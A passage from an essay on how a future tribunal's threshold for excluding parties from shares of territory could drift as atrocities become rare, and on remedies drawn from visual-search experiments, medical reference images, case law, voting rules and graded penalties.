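An excluded party is likely to object most to its exclusion, but it may have lost its vote along with its share. The remaining parties have divided that share among themselves and would have to give it back to readmit the party. If ten parties hold equal shares and exclude one, each of the other nine goes from 10 per cent of the total to 11.1. If three parties exclude one, the other two each go from 33 per cent to 50. The fewer parties there are, the more each would have to give up, and where territory is easier to defend than to seize, nobody could force them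 to do so. Parties might also exclude one another out of greed for these gains, calling whoever was next "abhorrent" as a pretext. That would lower the bar for exclusion even if their perception of harm had not changed.

People might also make their own reactions permanent. Forethought suggests that future people will be able to edit their beliefs and preferences directly, and that communities may put strong pressure on their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of unpopular views. Today, someone who has grown too strict can relax after meeting a few of the people they would exclude, but this would not work for someone who had made their abhorrence permanent, or for successors they had designed to share it. People would preserve a high threshold for exclusion if they fixed their reactions soon after the age of atrocities, but a low one if they waited until the threshold had sunk.

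However, those who remain after an exclusion also lose chances to trade. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the gains from trade grow as more people share power. Parties with unusual tastes are often the best trading partners, because they want things that nobody else is competing for. Those who remain therefore have a selfish reason to let excluded parties back in. But they would notice the loss of extra territory at once, and they might never find out what trades they were missing. On balance, the fifth premise seems likely to be true of a rule that gives the excluded party's share to everyone else, and much less likely to be true of one that holds the share in trust.

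### Attention and grounds for exclusion

Reasonable people will disagree most about the sixth premise, because in many settings it is sensible to move on to smaller problems when the big ones are solved. Kitsik defends a version of this view. A community has limited funding, time and space, so it can't give every problem priority. A problem is important enough to prioritize if solving it would serve the goals the community ought to have now. Once people have reached a goal, they should set another, and different problems may then deserve attention. For example, a society that had largely ended the worst sexual harassment at work might turn to subtler kinds, or to harassment in the street, and might reasonably stretch the term to cover them.

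If that is right, much of the widening is not a mistake. In a world without massacres, investigators, journalists and ethicists would have time to spare, and it would be reasonable for them to turn to other harms, some of which may be enormous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* leaves factory farming out of its count of atrocities for practical reasons, though its authors think it is arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. Some victims also depend entirely on other people having attention to spare. Forethought notes that much past progress came from mistreated groups who organised and protested, which chickens cannot do and which the makers of digital minds could design them never to do.

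An exclusion criterion, though, takes something away from people, so it needs a different justification from a decision about where to direct attention. Attention is limited, so harms are ranked against each other, and a harm can rise to the top of the list simply because the worse ones have gone. Whether someone deserves to lose a galaxy depends on what they would do with it. If a party would fill its galaxy with torment, everyone else has a strong reason to keep it out, and that reason is just as strong whether there are a thousand such parties or only one.

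Suppose that the world loses 10 units of value when it excludes a party, through lost trades and the good things that party would have done. Letting in a tormentor does 1,000 units of harm, and letting in someone who tells cruel jokes does 1, so only the tormentor is worth excluding. If every tormentor disappears, the joker becomes the worst person left, and it may well make sense to talk to them about the jokes. But excluding them would still lose 10 units of value to prevent 1 unit of harm. As the threshold for exclusion falls, the loss from each exclusion stays roughly the same while the harm it prevents shrinks, so at some point the rule does more damage than the people it excludes would have done.

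Kitsik reports a related worry from the philosopher Ishani Maitra about a concept of rape that includes statutory rape. Maitra thinks this concept groups acts that are not similar enough as wrongs and do not merit similar treatment. Kitsik thinks people can manage with broad categories because language is flexible. Spanish has one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes, but Spanish speakers still treat them differently. If "racist" covers a great deal, people can still say "slightly racist" or "extremely racist".

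That is a fair answer about conversation, but it doesn't apply to a rule with a single penalty. A speaker can qualify a judgment with "slightly", but a court that must either admit or exclude a party can't adjust the penalty to fit the offence. The broader the category becomes, the worse one penalty fits the cases inside it. Widening would be much less dangerous if milder offences could receive milder penalties.

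Someone could reply that the same act becomes worse in a gentler world, because people have fewer excuses for it. When meat is cheap and the alternatives are poor, a person who buys it may only be indifferent to how animals live. If perfect substitutes were free, anyone who still insisted on raising animals in cages would be showing something closer to a taste for their suffering. Mild cruelty therefore becomes better evidence of an abhorrent value as life gets easier. This is a good argument for looking harder at small offences in a peaceful age, but it doesn't lower the threshold for exclusion. The court would still be excluding people who want suffering for its own sake, and would only have found a new way to recognise them.

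Holding the present standard fixed is also dangerous. According to Forethought, people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong. Any utopia we designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser successors. If so, they will be right to condemn some of what we do, and a criterion that could never widen would protect our worst habits as well as our harmless ones.

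The sixth premise is therefore true of some widenings and false of others, and the reasons for a widening matter more than its size. If a future court excludes people who want factory farms because it has learned what chickens feel, that reason would also have applied in a violent century. If the court excludes people for rudeness because nobody worse is left, its reason depends on the absence of worse people, which the rude people did nothing to bring about.

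## What could hold a threshold steady

A court that excludes people for rudeness may sincerely believe it is applying its founders' standard, so telling it to be careful is unlikely to help. In the 2018 experiments, neither a warning nor the chance of a prize stopped students from widening their idea of "blue". A better remedy would change what judges see or limit what they can do once their judgment has shifted. The best-tested remedy comes from airport security and cancer screening, where the concern is missed targets. Researchers have tested it only on images.

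### Practice with frequent clear cases

If rarity moves a threshold, an institution could periodically make the rare thing common again. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 with simulated X-rays of luggage. People practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a target such as a gun or knife. They then searched 1,000 bags, 2 per cent of which contained a target, without learning whether they were right. Ten times during this search, they were given 40 extra bags, half of them with a target, and got feedback on each.

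People did not miss a larger share of the targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. But they raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only the bursts improved detection. The drawback was that the bursts used 200 targets, compared with about 20 in the ordinary bags.

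The remedy also works on professionals. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test in which airport screeners searched three sets of bags with few banned objects, a fourth with many, and a fifth with few again. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe report that in this study and one on cervical cancer screening, bursts of frequent targets also made people better at telling targets from everything else.

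Chen and Howe believed that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so they mixed known targets in throughout. Observers looked for a faint letter T that was present in 4 per cent of the test images, and the added images brought the overall figure to 44 per cent. The researchers told them about the added images and their purpose. The odds were about 11 to 1 that observers had a lower threshold for reporting a target than under a procedure in which two people checked every image, but only about 3 to 1 that they were more accurate. A second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, again produced more detections and more false alarms. So the method can shift people's thresholds even when they know about it, which matters because a tribunal could hardly hide such a programme from its judges for long.

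### How long the practice lasts

Wolfe later tested how long such effects last in *How one block of trials influences the next*. Over six days in June 2021, 803 people from 78 countries used a phone app to label pictures of skin lesions as melanoma, a cancer, or as a harmless mole. Each set had 80 pictures, of which 20 or 50 per cent showed melanomas, and people got feedback after every picture or none at all. The app assigned these four kinds of set at random, except that nobody did the same kind twice in a day. Wolfe analysed 2,080 pairs of consecutive sets in which people had clearly done better than guessing.

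After a set with feedback, people were more willing to answer "melanoma" in the next set if the earlier one had contained many melanomas, and less willing if it had contained few, whatever kind of set that next one was. The shifts were between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to between the 58th and 69th percentile for willingness or reluctance. Sets without feedback had no reliable effect on the next set.

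An earlier experiment, in which prevalence changed gradually, suggested that people's thresholds follow only the last two or three dozen images. Here, however, the effect was as large in the second half of the next set as in the first. It also did not fade noticeably with time, although it was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among the 40 per cent of pairs that were more than two hours apart. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, such as the capital of Sweden, that people don't forget within hours.

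He concludes that the effects can last for days, but the evidence for that is weaker. Only 16 per cent of the pairs were a day or more apart, which is about 330 pairs spread over sixteen combinations of sets. People also chose when to come back, and those who returned the next day may have been unusually attentive. Still, if the effects of practice with feedback last even a few hours, a court could hold a practice session every morning before hearing cases.

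### Which way practice would push judges

The airport remedy, which shows people frequent targets and gives them feedback, lowers their threshold for reporting a target. That is useful in airport screening, but elsewhere it could speed up the feared widening of what counts as harm. For example, a tribunal that trained its judges on frequent atrocities, with feedback on each case, might make them readier to exclude people.

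The set of lesions with *few* melanomas is a better model for preventing a category from widening. A court could have its judges decide eighty old cases, including sixteen in which its founders had excluded the person, and tell them the founders' decision after each one. The judges' most common mistake would probably be to exclude people the founders had admitted, so they would learn to exclude less readily.

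This training would be wrong for investigators who look for sadists who hide their aims, because it would teach them to overlook the few there are. The airport's bursts of practice would suit them better. An institution could use both kinds of practice if it kept the two jobs separate.

Showing judges many atrocities without giving them feedback might also help by raising their threshold through contrast, as students narrowed "blue" when blue dots became common. The lesion study offers little support for a lasting effect, because sets without feedback did not affect later judgments. But it is a poor test, since rarity without feedback had hardly moved people's thresholds.

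Whoever gives people feedback has a good deal of power over where they set their threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave misleading feedback. In one, the researchers told people they had missed targets that were never there, which made them readier to report targets. In another, on screening mammograms, a summary after each block exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. They then reported cancers so readily that the usual effect of rarity reversed. Even a periodic summary can apparently move a threshold if it is alarming enough. The author of a tribunal's annual report could therefore make the judges much stricter by dwelling on the one sadist they failed to identify.

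### Reference cases

Doctors have long graded dust disease in miners' lungs on a twelve-step scale by comparing each chest X-ray with a fixed set of standard images issued by the International Labour Organization. Even where the disease has almost vanished, doctors still have the same images of severe cases for comparison. If an image seems to conflict with the written description of a grade, the image takes precedence. The images reduce the room for judgment, but experienced doctors still disagree about the same X-ray.

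Standard images show moderate as well as severe disease. A list of only atrocities would lack those middle cases. It could help by showing judges the top of the scale, because extreme cases can limit how far a threshold moves. But a judge who had just read about a death camp would still have to decide whether a taste for harsh punishment was bad enough. To decide that, the judge needs cases close to the line, including the worst party the founders admitted and the mildest they excluded.

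Any list also directs attention towards things that resemble its contents. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 160 students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, both rare. The researchers scattered extra displays with known targets among the others. When all the known targets were Ts, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays but no more of the Os. Chen and Howe describe a similar result with luggage, where frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. A list of massacres might likewise do little to help judges recognise a farm of suffering digital minds. The known targets in the letter experiments helped mainly by affecting where people looked, so the result may not apply to reading an application at all, but the risk of overlooking what a list omits is worth taking seriously.

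Old cases can also be used to measure drift. Airport scanners in many countries project fictitious weapons into images of real passengers' bags, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running American test of schoolchildren, markers score some written answers from earlier years alongside new ones so that supervisors can tell whether marking has become harsher. A tribunal could do the same by adding disguised old cases to its list.

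The check would need many borderline old cases. If judges excluded four of ten in one decade and six of ten in the next, the difference could easily be chance. A rise from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100 would be hard to explain without a real shift in their standard. A court that heard one case a month could not collect that many in a reasonable time, and its judges would soon recognise the famous ones. The check also can't show whether the new standard is worse than the old one, only that it is different.

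### Ratings instead of yes or no

Some employers use rating scales that give an example for each point. For a shop assistant, the lowest point might be "argues with customers about refunds" and the highest "offers a refund before the customer asks". A court could write a similar scale of severity and set the exclusion threshold at one of its points. Agreement between raters is not evidence that such a scale prevents drift, because two managers who use it may agree closely this year and still both become stricter over the next ten years.

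Giving people more answer options doesn't by itself hold their threshold steady. Parducci's students used a rating scale and the Pennsylvania judges could choose any number of months, but the other cases they saw still influenced both groups' judgments. Neither group had to compare each case with a fixed example, so these results don't show whether doing that would help.

Ratings help people see what has changed. If a court records only that it excluded someone, a later reader can't tell whether the judges thought the conduct was worse than their predecessors did or had lowered the threshold for exclusion. If the court also recorded a severity of 40 and a threshold of 35, the reader could consider each possibility separately, and a lawyer could ask why similar conduct scored 30 a century earlier.

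### A written minimum and the cost of freezing it

A written minimum severity can still shift as courts apply it. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to violate the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. It found that five techniques used on prisoners, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman but not torture. In *Selmouni v France* (1999), it said that acts it had once called inhuman might count as torture in future because standards were rising. In *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015), it held that police officers had subjected two brothers to degrading treatment by slapping each of them once.

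The requirement of a minimum stayed in place throughout, but the conduct that met it became milder, which many people would call progress. The change shows that a phrase such as "minimum level of severity" can't keep a threshold steady by itself. It is not good evidence of prevalence-induced concept change, since the judges gave their reasons openly and the two later cases concerned different kinds of violence from the first.

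More specific wording would hold a threshold steadier, but it could also preserve the standard's errors and omissions. In 1780 English law made sodomy a hanging offence and allowed the slave trade. If Parliament had written an unchangeable exclusion criterion that year, the criterion might have permanently shut out gay men and admitted slave traders. Omissions are harder to notice than errors because nobody has to defend them.

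A partial freeze has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a court starts with a threshold of 50, then learns from good evidence about what some creatures feel that the right threshold is 20. If it gives equal weight to the original threshold and the new evidence, it will settle at 35. Everyone whose conduct falls between 20 and 35 will then keep a share that the court has good reason to deny them. Giving weight to the original threshold slows justified and unjustified falls by the same amount, because the weight doesn't depend on the reasons for the change.

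A court could instead require anyone who wanted to widen the criterion to produce an old case in which judges had admitted someone for similar conduct, and to show what people had since learned about that conduct. The absence of worse conduct would not count as a reason. This would not stop every mistaken widening, because people are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already want to do, but the judges would at least see the old case before they voted.

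A language model used to judge harm might resist drift, but it might also ignore a deliberate change to the definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models that judge whether requests are safe and found that most verdicts stayed the same when the models received new context. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the models changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts on one set of requests, but they should have changed more than 15 per cent.

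### A higher vote for widening

A constitution could require more votes to widen the criterion than to narrow it. Suppose a panel of nine, with new members each year, votes on whether to use a wider or a narrower version. Each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the wider one. If either change took a simple majority, the wider version would be in force about 73 per cent of the time. If widening took seven votes and narrowing took five, that would fall to about 46 per cent.

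This guards against a small shift much better than against a large one that everybody shares. If each member had a 90 per cent chance of preferring the wider version, at least seven of the nine would vote for it about 95 per cent of the time, and a majority would almost never vote to narrow it again.

A vote on the rule also doesn't control how judges apply it. To do that, the constitution would have to require seven votes for each exclusion, which would let more would-be tormentors through. If each judge has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a would-be tormentor, requiring five votes excludes 98 per cent of them, while requiring seven excludes only 74 per cent.

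Whether the stricter vote is worthwhile depends on how rare tormentors are. In the earlier figures, a tormentor does 1,000 units of harm, someone who tells cruel jokes does 1, and every exclusion loses 10. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to exclude the joker, requiring seven votes saves about 4.5 units for each joker who applies and loses about 240 for each tormentor. The stricter vote is therefore better only when there are more than about 53 jokers for every tormentor. These numbers are invented, but in general, as atrocious values become rarer among applicants, it makes sense to demand more agreement before excluding anybody, which is the opposite of what judges with a falling threshold would do.

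### Lesser responses for lesser wrongs

None of these remedies is sure to keep a threshold steady, so it also helps to limit the damage when one moves, for example by allowing graded decisions. In Pennsylvania, where judges could vary the sentence, the shift added about two months to defendants' sentences. If judges could only have chosen between release and life imprisonment, the same shift might have sent some defendants to prison for life.

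A tribunal could have a similar range of responses. It might forbid a party that favors harsh punishment from creating beings that can suffer, but otherwise leave its galaxy alone. It could station inspectors with a party whose aims were unclear. It would reserve exclusion for those who wanted torment for its own sake, and the mildest cases would face criticism at most.

But people may use penalties more often when they are mild. Criminologists call this net-widening. A court that gains an alternative to prison may use it on offenders it would previously have let go, as well as on those it would have locked up. Suppose a tribunal used to exclude five parties at a loss of 10 units each, for a total of 50. If it now also restricts 200 others at a loss of 1 unit each, the total rises to 250, five times as much. Each restriction looks harmless, so nobody has much reason to fight it. A tribunal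 with lesser penalties would therefore also need to set how serious conduct must be before the mildest one applies.

For the gravest cases, the tribunal could hold the party's share in trust and set a date for a new hearing, where different judges would review the original file alongside the reference cases. This would make it possible to reverse a mistaken exclusion without giving a galaxy to a tormentor in the meantime. The party would still lose whatever it could have done before the new hearing, which might be a very long time away. The arrangement would also require trustees who gain nothing by keeping the share.
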